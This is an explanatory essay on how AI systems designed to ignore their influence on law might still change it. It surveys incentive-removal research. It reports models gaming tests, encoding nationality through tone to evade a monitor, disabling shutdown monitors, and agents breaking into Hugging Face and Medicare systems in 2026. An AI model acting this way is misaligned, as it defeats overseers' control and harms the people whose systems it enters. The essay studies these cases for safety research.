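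A delivery planner's diagram will almost always pass Carey's test for a possible impact incentive, because the planner's score has to depend on its deliveries and the city council can respond to them. Designers therefore can't use the diagram to determine whether the planner will change the law much. They also need estimates of how the council would respond to each plan, and a measure of legal distance that doesn't count a corrected comma and a repeal as equal changes.

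Carey's two tests for intention also distinguish the choice of lobbying from the choice of dawn parking. The first test gives the rejected plan the chosen plan's effect on the law. If the rejected plan would then have scored at least as well as the chosen one, the planner intended to influence the law. In the first example, the ordinary planner chose lobbying, which scored 94.5, over dawn parking, which scored 93. With lobbying's 0.95 chance of an amendment, dawn parking would have scored 99.5, so the planner intended to influence the law. The second test gives the chosen plan the rejected plan's effect on the law. With dawn parking's 0.30 chance of an amendment, lobbying would have scored 88, which is less than 93, so the result is the same. For the discounting planner, swapping the plans' effects on the law changes no scores, so by both tests it chose dawn parking without intending to influence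 the law.

### When something else stands in for the law

So far the planner has known exactly how residents and the law each affect its costs. A planner that learns this from past records may get it wrong, and may then act as though it were still trying to change the law.

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) discusses a system that chooses posts for a website and earns a reward for each click. To remove its reason to influence users' opinions, the paper proposes rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of users' original opinions. But the paper warns that the lack of an incentive to control one variable means little in practice if other variables act as "proxies" for it, because a system with a reason to control a proxy might make the same decisions as one with a reason to control the opinions themselves. The click predictions would therefore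 have to leave out the effect of changed opinions. The paper suggests that designers might achieve this by training the prediction model on users who had each seen only one post.

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman developed an objection to this design, and Farquhar and colleagues cite that objection as closely related to their own concerns. Armstrong and Gorman's example is a mobile game whose operator makes money when players buy weapons. The game matches each new player against a stronger one, who carries either a longsword or an expensive, flashy mace. The weapons are equally good, and new players know this at first. A player who loses to the mace comes to overrate it and buys one. To stop the game from exploiting this, its designers have the matching system predict purchases as if players still ranked the weapons as they did at first.

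Losing to the mace changes how a player ranks the weapons, but it also teaches the player to use a mace. The system has records of players who learned to use swords and kept their original ranking, and of players who learned to use maces and changed it. To follow its instructions, it has to predict what a player would buy after learning to use maces but keeping the original ranking, and its records include no such player. The records equally support the theory that players buy the weapon they rank highest and the theory that they buy the weapon they have learned to use. If the system adopts the theory about skill, it predicts that players will buy the mace even with their original ranking, and it keeps matching them against the mace.

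Ranking and skill have mutual information here, which means that knowing one gives you information about the other. If the flashy weapon had been another sword, both matches would have taught the same skill, and the designers' remedy would have worked.

The same problem could arise with law. Suppose that, in all the planner's records, the council loosened the ordinance exactly when at least five hundred residents had written letters, and deliveries became 10 points cheaper each time. The records would fit equally well whether the amendment or the letters caused the saving. The path-specific objective holds the ordinance at its counterfactual value but lets the number of letters vary with the plan. If the planner's model treats the letters as the cause, the planner subtracts 10 points whenever it expects fewer than five hundred letters. Its scores for the three plans in the first example then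 return to 93, 88.2 and 94.5, so it lobbies again. It does so to collect letters, but the council still amends the ordinance.

Everitt, who had helped develop the original design, accepted much of the objection. He agreed that an agent without a control incentive over a variable can still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the agent's score are statistically dependent. He defended a narrower claim, that influencing a variable can be one of the agent's subgoals only if the diagram allows the incentive. To make this clearer, he and his co-authors changed the name from "control incentive," which they had used in 2020, to "instrumental control incentive" in *Agent Incentives* (2021). *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* explains that the new name refers to control as an instrumental goal, as opposed to control that arises as a side effect or through mutual information.

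Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than this suggested, because an agent can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt conceded that there might be subtleties. The new name makes clear what the incentive means, but it doesn't help a designer whose planner has learned to value letters.

The letters and the dawn parking need different remedies. The planner that seeks letters is mistaken about what lowers its costs, and records from cities where residents wrote in and the council did nothing would help to correct it. The designers could also protect the number of letters, as they do the ordinance, but each variable they protect is one more consequence of its plans that the planner ignores. Farquhar and colleagues' proof still holds because it concerns an agent that is optimal for the true path-specific objective, and this planner is optimising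 a poor estimate of it.

The planner that parks in side streets at dawn has not made a mistake, because it could know exactly how the council would react and still choose the same plan. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the content that most interests a user, given their current views, also happens to radicalise them. A recommender with no reason to change anyone's views would still show it. The researchers call for work on such "incentivized side-effects" and suggest that agents with path-specific objectives could help in studying them.

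Carey gives another example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of how hard it can be to tell a side effect from an aim. A Q-learning system estimates how much reward each action will lead to and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as the agent, it has an instrumental control incentive over its future situation, because a better situation brings more reward. But if we treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its effect on the future is a side effect. The physical system is the same in both descriptions, and Carey warns that the supposed side effect may still be finely tuned to the system's objective.

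A delivery planner could have this problem if it chose plans from a table of past results. Those results would include savings from loosened ordinances, so the planner would favour plans that had loosened them. A diagram of the choosing step alone would show no path through the law. To find the incentive, designers would also need to diagram the process that fills in the table.

### When indifference is enough

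Removing an incentive may not be enough for safety, so Farquhar and colleagues add a condition that they call stability. A system is stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a system that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box. It opens easily with the right pressure in the right places, but someone who fumbles with it at random, or even uses it as a mallet, won't open it.

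Farquhar and colleagues also compare the distinction to one in computing, where a safe system withstands ordinary behaviour and a secure one withstands malicious attackers. If a program makes users type out a command before it deletes their files, they are unlikely to delete anything by accident, but the step won't stop an attacker. Requiring a secret password protects against both. Farquhar and colleagues consider their method most useful for systems that are safe but not secure. Such systems need protection from deliberate influence, which the method provides by removing the AI's incentive to influence them.

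Where stability holds, indifference has advantages. The designers don't have to decide which ordinance is best or how much legal change is too much, and the law can still change for other reasons. Carey makes a similar point about recommender systems, whose users may discover new interests and change their preferences. Designers may welcome this as long as the system isn't manipulating anyone. A council might likewise loosen its ordinance because newer vans are quieter, and an indifferent planner would have no reason to interfere.

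In the first example, the design would work well if dawn parking raised the chance of an amendment only from 0.02 to 0.03. The planner would still choose dawn parking, and discounting would have cut the chance from 0.95 to 0.03. The original version goes wrong because the council reacts strongly to a plan that wasn't aimed at it. Even that reaction isn't necessarily harmful. If the council protects residents' streets because they asked it to, many people would say the law has worked as it should. Stability concerns harm, so designers have to judge which legal changes would be bad as well as how likely they are.

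The comparison with a puzzle box can also mislead, because a planner doesn't act at random. Suppose the company can put up to two hundred vans in the side streets. Each van adds 0.01 points to the planner's score and 0.14 percentage points to the chance that the council changes the law, which is 2 per cent with no vans. A dispatcher who picked the number at random would send a hundred vans on average, for an average chance of 16 per cent. The discounting planner always sends all two hundred, because each one slightly improves its score, and this raises the chance to 30 per cent. A law that could withstand random behaviour might therefore not withstand an optimiser that ignores its effect on the law.

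Farquhar and colleagues point out that one example of ordinary behaviour with bad results is enough to show that a system is unstable, but stability seems hard to prove. Any harm an agent could cause deliberately, it could also cause by taking the same action for unrelated reasons. They conclude that proving stability is "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree", and add that several earlier proposals to remove incentives also depended on stability without acknowledging it.

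They think it may be reasonable to assume that a system is stable if designers can isolate it, as with the code that implements a reward function, or if it already withstands competing pressures. They put people's political preferences in the second group because, they argue, most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. Carey is more cautious and says it is an open question when the variables in his examples are robust to unintentional influence. Law already withstands pressure from many sides, but legislatures and courts exist partly to respond to what people and companies do, so designers can't just assume the law is stable.

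## How could an AI change the law without aiming to?

Some kinds of law are much easier to change by accident than others. To amend the United States Constitution, two-thirds of each house of Congress normally have to propose the new text and three-quarters of the states have to ratify it. But a traffic warden can change how a parking rule works on one street by patrolling it less often. So designers who want to know whether the law is stable enough for an indifferent AI need to consider each kind separately.

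| Kind of law | Who has to act for it to change | How ordinary conduct can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutions and statutes | Several bodies, most of which can block the change | A harm or a novelty alarms voters and legislators |
| Agency rules and guidance | One agency, usually after public consultation for binding rules but often without it for guidance | Questions and filings show the agency which points to settle |
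| Case law | One court, subject to appeal | Decisions to settle or fight determine which disputes judges see |
| Open standards, such as reasonable care | A court applying the same words to new habits | Common practice becomes evidence of what is reasonable |
| Enforcement practice | Officials, often without any formal decision | Activity outgrows the number of inspectors |

The rows are ordered roughly by how much agreement it takes to change each kind of law, from most to least. This order is an inference from how American and similar legal systems work, and it has exceptions. For example, courts can change what a constitution means without amending its text.

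An AI could change the law by deliberately lobbying, but the routes described below don't need any lobbying. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, had an OpenAI language model judge whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies and draft letters to the bills' sponsors. It judged relevance correctly in 75.1 per cent of 485 cases, while always answering "not relevant" would have scored 70.9 per cent. Its first letter for a drug company largely supported a bill to negotiate drug prices. It pressed the company's interests properly only after Nay told it to seek profit and hide the motive. That model is long out of date, and governments have since brought AI closer to the drafting of law. Kolt cites a report that the US Department of Transportation plans to write regulations with AI. An influence-discounting design would remove an agent's own reason to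 lobby. But Nay also worried about a "slow drift", in which AI lobbying gradually moves policy away from what citizens want, even without a strongly goal-directed AI behind it.

### Legislatures that react to harm

A bill usually has to pass several veto points, which are stages where someone can block it. Suppose a national bill to restrict delivery vans faces five of them and has an even chance at each. If $q_i$ is its chance of passing stage $i$ once it has passed the earlier ones, its chance of becoming law is

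$$P = q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4 q_5 = 0.5^5 \approx 0.03.$$

If the vans annoy one committee enough to raise its figure to 0.8, $P$ rises only to 0.05. If they cause a disaster that raises all five figures to 0.8, $P$ rises to about 0.33. Veto points therefore protect existing law much better against conduct that bothers one group of lawmakers than against an event that alarms all of them.

Such an event preceded the modern American law on drug safety, as Carol Ballentine described in 1981 in *FDA Consumer*, the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than a hundred people died. The company hadn't tested the medicine for safety, and federal law didn't require it to. Congress had been considering a stronger law since 1933, and in 1938 it passed the Federal Food, Drug,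 and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The company hadn't wanted such a law, so this was an incidental legal change caused by humans.

A law-following AI could change the law in the same way, by choosing a plan that is lawful only because nobody has thought to forbid it. The better an agent is at finding lawful plans no one has tried, the more often it will do something legislators have never considered. Some of those plans will be harmless, but a legislature may still want a rule for them.

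### How governments reacted to AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the attack with a letter to OpenAI. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that an independent assessment by the research organisation METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. If so, they weren't seeking anything from the Senate. Hawley also accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue.

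An inquiry doesn't itself change the law. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that most proposed AI regulation has not even reached a committee vote, and calls the investigation "a mild concession" to growing opposition to the industry. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that lawmakers seemed to be reacting to an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety as well as to the agents. It also notes that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed in Congress over the years.

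In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

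OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he called the breaches accidental and said OpenAI would support tighter rules, such as mandatory reporting. The government was then still considering whether it needed more regulation.

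On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the incident. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The review also recommended considering changes to the criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm done by their models.

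These are still plans. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on reporting, which is only that the government "consider" a mandatory scheme. On 1 December, Information Age said the government might introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. None of the sources found reported that either country had changed its law because of these incidents.

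If Australia passes such a law, the agent's contribution will be hard to measure, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the breach. The government had already announced an office to coordinate AI oversight earlier in 2026. The Straits Times also cites a survey from August, before the public knew about the Medicare breach, in which 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity. Some of the new law might therefore have passed without the breach. The proposals for rapid reporting and a failure-to-prevent offence fit the details of the incident more closely, but the demand for rapid reporting is probably a response to the company's delay more than to anything the agent did.

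Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct implications of the incident were minor, but he called it serious because similar incidents elsewhere might do more damage. Designers who estimated the political reaction to an agent's plan from the direct damage alone would have underestimated the reaction to this incident. The Straits Times describes Medicare as a prized and trusted institution, which helps explain why the breach dominated headlines.

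Officials in both countries moved towards stricter rules, although the agents apparently weren't trying to influence them. That supports the general point that an AI can affect the law without aiming to. But none of the reports found describes these agents as influence-discounting, so the incidents don't test that design. They also don't show what a law-following AI would do, since the agents entered systems without permission. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the Australian government was considering whether the breach was illegal.

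### Agencies that answer the questions they receive

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments before making it binding. They can often skip this step when they issue guidance, which explains how they read existing rules. Guidance is therefore easier to change, and people who ask an agency questions can influence what its guidance covers.

Companies sometimes ask the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission whether they would object if the company left a shareholder's proposal out of the material for its annual meeting. In Staff Legal Bulletin No. 14 (2001), the staff gave general guidance on questions that had come up in these requests. Most companies ask because they need an answer for their own meeting, though one might ask as part of a campaign for a looser rule. Even when companies aren't campaigning, the staff learn from their requests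 which points need settling for everyone.

Thousands of delivery planners could have the same effect on a transport department. Each might ask the department whether idling at a kerb counts as stopping, to help it choose a route. The department might then publish guidance to avoid answering each planner separately. If cyclists and residents asked far fewer questions, the guidance would deal mostly with the problems of vans. The planners would have influenced the department's priorities without arguing for any particular answer.

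The risk may be greater if the department also uses AI to draft its rules. Kolt expects most agents to rely on a small number of underlying models, so one model's quirks could spread to many apparently separate agents. A planner and the department's drafting system might therefore read an ambiguous word the same way. The planners' habits would then seem to confirm the draft, although both came from the same model. Kolt also warns that AI systems could produce rules faster than people can learn them.

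### Which disputes reach a judge

Courts make case law only from the disputes that reach them. In "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead" (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter compared people who rarely go to court with repeat players, such as insurers, that handle many similar cases. A repeat player can care about the rule a case might create as well as the money at stake. It can deliberately settle cases likely to produce an unfavorable precedent and fight those likely to produce a favorable one, which Galanter called playing for rules.

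An AI that settles claims purely to save money can also affect which cases judges see. In a hypothetical city, residents sue the delivery company over damaged kerbs. A claimant who wins receives 10 points, defending a claim costs the company 1 point, and every claimant will accept 5 points to settle. If $p$ is the claimant's chance of winning, the company's expected cost of going to court is $1 + 10p$, so the AI settles whenever $p$ is above 0.4. Judges see only the weaker claims, and the company wins most of them. A later judge who reads those decisions may conclude that the law gives residents little protection.

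A discounting planner would do the same, because it counts only the costs of each case. The design would still remove some of the behaviour Galanter described. If a claimant with an even chance of winning held out for 7 points, a company worried about precedent might pay. The discounting planner would go to court because its expected cost there is 6 points, and it would sometimes lose and create a precedent in favour of residents.

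The effect on the law also depends on why the weaker claims are weak. If residents lose because they can't prove which van hit the kerb, the judges say little about the company's legal duties. The law is more likely to shift if the claims raise different legal arguments and the planner always settles the ones that rely on the most promising argument.

A planner that always obeys the law could affect case law in another way. People often challenge an ordinance in court after officials charge them with breaking it. If obedient AI planners made nearly all deliveries, there would be fewer defendants to challenge an ordinance, and an invalid one might stay in force for longer. This is an inference from Kolt's warning that perfect enforcement could obstruct reform, because officials might punish people before they could challenge a law effectively. Incidental legal change includes any departure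 from the baseline that the AI causes, so preventing a change that would otherwise have happened also counts.

### Habits that become legal standards

Negligence law generally requires people to take reasonable care, and courts look partly at common practice to decide what that means. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Other tugs had received weather warnings by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working radio sets. Most of the industry didn't supply them, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

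The case shows that custom influences the legal standard but doesn't determine it, and that one group's precautions can make another group look careless. The captains who listened to the forecast wanted to protect their boats and had no need to think about tort law. If AI planners checked live camera footage before every turn, a court might begin to expect more of human drivers. Kolt warns that AI lawmakers could set standards of care that people can't meet. Custom could move the standard in that direction even if people wrote all the laws.

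People can also change the law by being cautious about it. When American courts decide whether someone may use copyrighted material without permission, they consider the harm to the copyright owner's market, which can include lost licence fees. James Gibson, in "Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law" (2007), argued that cautious users often buy licences they don't need, and that courts then treat the resulting market as a reason to require licences. The buyers gradually expand copyright, although they would be better off if it were narrower.

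A law-following AI could easily repeat this pattern. If its designers tell it to avoid legal risk, it may buy a licence whenever the law is unclear, and millions of such purchases could reduce what everyone else may copy for free. Scoring the AI's choices under counterfactual law wouldn't discourage these purchases. The designers could reduce the problem by letting the AI take modest legal risks, but it would then sometimes break the law by mistake.

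Courts may also adopt organisations' own ideas of what compliance looks like, a process Lauren Edelman called legal endogeneity. In *Working Law* (2016), she examined what American employers did after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out what compliance required. Employers wrote policies and set up grievance procedures based on their personnel departments' idea of compliance. Judges increasingly treated these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers wanted protection from lawsuits, but Edelman's explanation doesn't require them to have planned to change the law.

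This is closer to incidental legal change than to regulatory capture, which an industry usually pursues on purpose. An AI that plans deliveries might log its legal checks before every stop because the logs make disputes cheaper to resolve under current law. After seeing thousands of these logs, judges might start to treat a complete log as proof of reasonable care. The legal standard would then depend partly on a document the AI produces, even if the checks did little to protect pedestrians. A court could prevent this by asking each time whether the checks reduced accidents, but that takes more work than reading a log.

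### Enforcement that can't keep up

In "Regulatory Entrepreneurship" (2017), Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry described companies, such as Uber and Airbnb, for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company may expand quickly where its service is illegal or legally uncertain, then ask its customers for political support. By the time officials try to enforce the rules, so many people use the service that a ban would be unpopular.

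In these cases the companies wanted the law to change. A discounting planner would have no such aim, but it could still expand quickly because more deliveries raise its score. If it relied on a doubtful reading of the ordinance, shoppers might come to depend on the service before a court ruled on that reading. The council would then face the same political problem that Pollman and Barry describe.

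An AI that plans deliveries can weaken enforcement by increasing the number of vans in a city, even if its own vans obey every rule. Suppose a city's wardens can check 400 vans a day, and the fine for stopping on the shopping streets before ten is 50 points. With 500 vans in the city, each has an 80 per cent chance of being checked, so a driver who stops early expects to lose 40 points. If AI planning makes deliveries cheaper and the number of vans rises to 4,000, the chance falls to 10 per cent and the expected fine to 5 points. The ordinance then no longer deters a rival driver who saves 10 points by stopping early, even though its text hasn't changed.

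Kolt describes a more general version of this problem, in which very large numbers of AI agents make decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. A test of one van, or even one company's fleet, wouldn't reveal the effect on the wardens. The designers would need to consider how many similar agents operate in the city.

The city might respond by using AI to check every van. Kolt points out that officials have always detected only some breaches because their staff is limited, and that AI could remove this limit. Drivers who had relied on occasional leniency, for instance when unloading for a disabled customer, would then face stricter enforcement than the council had ever applied. More traffic could therefore make enforcement looser or harsher, depending on how the city responded.

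Changes in enforcement are usually easier to reverse than changes in statutes. A council can hire more wardens within months, while a statute passed after a scandal may last for decades because the same veto points that delayed its passage also make it hard to repeal. But lax enforcement can also become hard to reverse if enough shopkeepers and customers have come to depend on early deliveries.

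## What do experiments show once the incentive is gone?

We found no experiment that tests whether an AI designed to ignore its influence on the law still changes it by accident. The closest evidence comes from simulations that replace the law with something simpler, such as where a person is standing or which articles a website's readers like. They mostly test whether removing an incentive stops deliberate influence, and only one also measures how much influence remains as a side effect.

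### Pushing someone off a path

Farquhar and colleagues ran the simplest test. An agent scores points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long path, the ice cream melts first and the agent scores 1. The short path is worth 10, but a person is blocking it and the agent can't walk past. The agent can clear the short path by pushing the person into the river, without losing points. The person's position is the protected variable, as the law is for the delivery planner.

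An ordinary agent that maximises its score pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective scores each action as if the person would stay where they are now. On that assumption, pushing gains it nothing, so it takes the long path.

Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. This agent sometimes pushes the person by accident, which clears the short path, and then deliberately takes that path. To compare the agents, the researchers also calculated a corrected score that subtracts 11 points for pushing.

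| Agent | Behaviour | Average score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific, no random actions | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The two scores in the last row differ by about half a point, which implies the fallible agent pushes the person in roughly one run in twenty. Farquhar and colleagues think the agent is often right to take the short path afterwards, since going the long way wouldn't get the person out of the river. A planner with the same objective would likewise start using the shopping streets if it had accidentally caused the council to open them, and it would have no reason to reverse the change.

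The test leaves out the kind of side effect that dawn parking causes. The path-specific agent moves the person only by random error, whereas the planner's best-scoring plan changes the ordinance. Adding a cycle route that is worth 1.1 points and always knocks the person into the river would reproduce that kind of side effect. The path-specific agent would take that route every time, because 1.1 is more than 1 and the person's fall doesn't affect the comparison.

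### Recommending articles

Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment does include a side effect of good performance. It uses a simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). A recommender sees each user's type and picks a type of article to show. Users who like their recommendations visit more often. Users also become more interested in whatever the site shows them. Krueger and colleagues based the latter effect on evidence that people find a fake news story more believable if they have seen it before.

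The experiment had 10 user types, 10 article types and 20 copies of the site. Each recommender learned from its users' clicks, and every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become easier to predict, so it creates an incentive to change users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues protected those interests but not users' loyalty to the site, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

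To remove the incentive, they changed the score used for selection. The new score measured how well each recommender would have done if users' interests had developed without its influence. They tried three baselines for that development:

- Interests stay as they were at the start.
- Interests develop as they would under a recommender that picks articles at random.
- Each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular with that user at every step.

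Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three baselines slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, and the random recommender did marginally best. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15 per cent to training time. But interests continued to drift, and even recommenders that picked articles at random and learned nothing caused some drift.

Accurate recommendations cause more drift than random ones because they show each user the same type of article more often. Suppose each showing adds 0.003 to a reader's interest in that type. Over 100 recommendations, an accurate recommender might show a keen gardener 80 gardening articles, adding 0.24 to their interest in gardening. A random recommender would show about ten articles of each type and add 0.03 to each interest, so the balance among the reader's interests would change much less. Showing people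 what they like is enough to cause this change, even if the recommender isn't aiming for it.

The legal counterpart of an accurate recommender is a competent planner. Suppose a planner has two hundred vans to park at dawn, in a city with a hundred residential streets where this is allowed. If it chose streets at random, each would get about two vans, and few residents would complain. A better planner would put fifty vans in each of the four streets nearest the shops. Residents there would have a strong reason to organise, and the council would have a specific problem to solve. The planner would therefore become more likely to change the law as it got better at its job, even with no incentive to do so.

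This comparison is an inference. On the news site, users' growing interest in familiar topics makes them easier to predict, which helps the recommender. In the ice cream test, moving the person also helps the agent. An important difference from law is that neither experiment covers a protected variable that tends to change to the agent's disadvantage, as in the earlier example of a stricter ordinance, where discounting made legal change more likely.

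### Moving recommenders between sites

Krueger and colleagues had already tried another remedy, called context swapping, on the simulated news site. It trains many recommenders at once and moves each one to a different copy of the site after every step. If a recommender makes its users easier to predict, the next recommender on that copy benefits.

Krueger and colleagues first tested context swapping on a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point immediately and raises it by one point in the next round. An agent trained to maximise only its current score should therefore defect, and agents under ordinary training almost always did. When the researchers also selected agents by their results, as on the news site, many agents learned to cooperate. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to its level under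 ordinary training in most versions of the game, though in one version agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

On the news site, Farquhar and colleagues later found that context swapping reduced the drift in users' interests at first but increased it by the end of training. Changing users at every step slowed the recommenders' learning, so they initially had less effect on anyone's interests. But it also acted as regularisation, helping the recommenders learn patterns that held beyond one group of users. This eventually made them more accurate, which caused more drift.

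The method also leaves part of the incentive in place, because each recommender returns to the same copy of the site after a full rotation and can still gain from changes it made there earlier. If a company rotated its planners among cities but scored the whole fleet together, there would be a further problem, since a looser ordinance would raise that score whichever planner was in the city. The company could also mistake slow learning for safety, because a trial lasting a few months might end before the planners had become good enough to provoke a council.

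Krueger and colleagues found that an incentive can affect an agent's behaviour even without this kind of selection. They trained five Q-learning systems, which estimate the reward for each action from experience, to maximise only their current score in the cooperation game. Three of them kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. These systems usually repeated their previous choice, so when they cooperated, they often received the extra point for having cooperated in the round before. They credited that point to their current choice instead of the earlier one. The planner that valued residents' letters made a similar mistake.

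### Tests on language models

Researchers have since tried to remove incentives from language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. In their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an agent's reward for each step is any immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count towards earlier ones, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick for later. A delivery planner trained this way would earn a dispatcher's approval for today's routes, and a looser ordinance next year would add nothing to today's reward.

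In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it received less measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had kept separate.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, whereas cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For example, it described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh.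 Under MONA, changing the stated nationality didn't affect the model's accuracy.

These experiments measured multi-step tricks that raised the agent's reward. They didn't measure side effects on something the agent had no reason to influence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also say that MONA removes the training incentive for such tricks but doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid them. An overseer who expected residents to object could give dawn parking a low rating, but this would work by adding a reason to avoid the plan.

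The incentive can also return through the overseer's approval. In another version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, and the model again learned to convey nationality through tone. Similarly, a dispatcher who approved routes after seeing which ones had lowered costs could again give a planner a reason to seek a looser ordinance, because some of those savings would come from changes in the law.

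*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examines one of the original experiments, in which an agent on a grid can block a camera to score twice. In the original data, an ordinary agent did this 91.5 per cent of the time and a MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent still never blocked the camera, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer. Heath thinks the agent had probably trained too little, since this was a small pilot. An agent can therefore have a low rate of misconduct simply because it does little of anything, just as a planner that sent out no vans would rarely provoke a council.

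Removing an agent's incentive to influence others can also remove behaviour that its designers want. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, used path-specific objectives in two small games where one agent could mislead another. In the first game, the objective produced an honest agent. In the second, the agent could score only by influencing how the other player bet on a hidden number. Reporting the number honestly was usually the agent's best strategy, but misreporting it sometimes scored higher. The objective ignored the influence of both honest and false reports, so the agent learned nothing, not even to report honestly. Similarly, a delivery planner might have no reason to warn the council about a dangerous junction if its objective ignored every effect on the council's decisions.

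The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) is closer to the influence-discounting design for law. It aims to make AI agents accept shutdown and changes to their goals. It scores each action as if the agent had refused the shutdown or change without penalty, then adds a small bonus for accepting it. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing either one.

Hudson tested this by instructing three language models to follow the modified goal. The models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told only to pass the tests, the models disabled the monitor in 73.4 per cent of runs. Under the modified goal, they disabled it in 1.0 per cent of runs but still cheated in 92.2 per cent, and the monitor caught the cheating nearly every time.

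The change in how often the monitor was disabled is the best evidence found that instructions alone can remove an incentive. But Hudson didn't measure accidental interference with shutdown, and he warns that an AI might prevent shutdown "as an unintended side effect". He also notes that his method doesn't discourage actions that prevent shutdown if the agent loses nothing by taking them.

### Agents without a diagram

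A language model's behaviour comes from the text it learned from, its later training and its current instructions, so designers can't delete the arrow from its actions to the law. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues instead draw a causal influence diagram of the training objective and prove that MONA's objective gives the agent no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards. The proof covers only the incentives from that training objective, so it doesn't rule out habits the model acquired elsewhere. A planner might write to the council because it had read many accounts of companies doing so, even if it gained nothing from the letter.

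*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a small example of an agent favouring an action that gains it nothing. A language-model agent had two equally good routes across a grid, one of which contained a useless key. It picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. An AI system could similarly favour actions that resemble lobbying, even if it ignored the reward from a legal change.

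Designers can look for an incentive by observing behaviour instead of drawing a diagram. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) compares how often agents take a permitted action when it helps their task and when it doesn't. To apply this to law, a tester could let a planner write to the council in two simulated cities, only one of which has an ordinance that would lower the planner's costs if loosened. If the planner wrote more often in that city, that would suggest it was still trying to change the law. If it wrote equally often in both, the letters would look more like a habit, but they could still influence the council.

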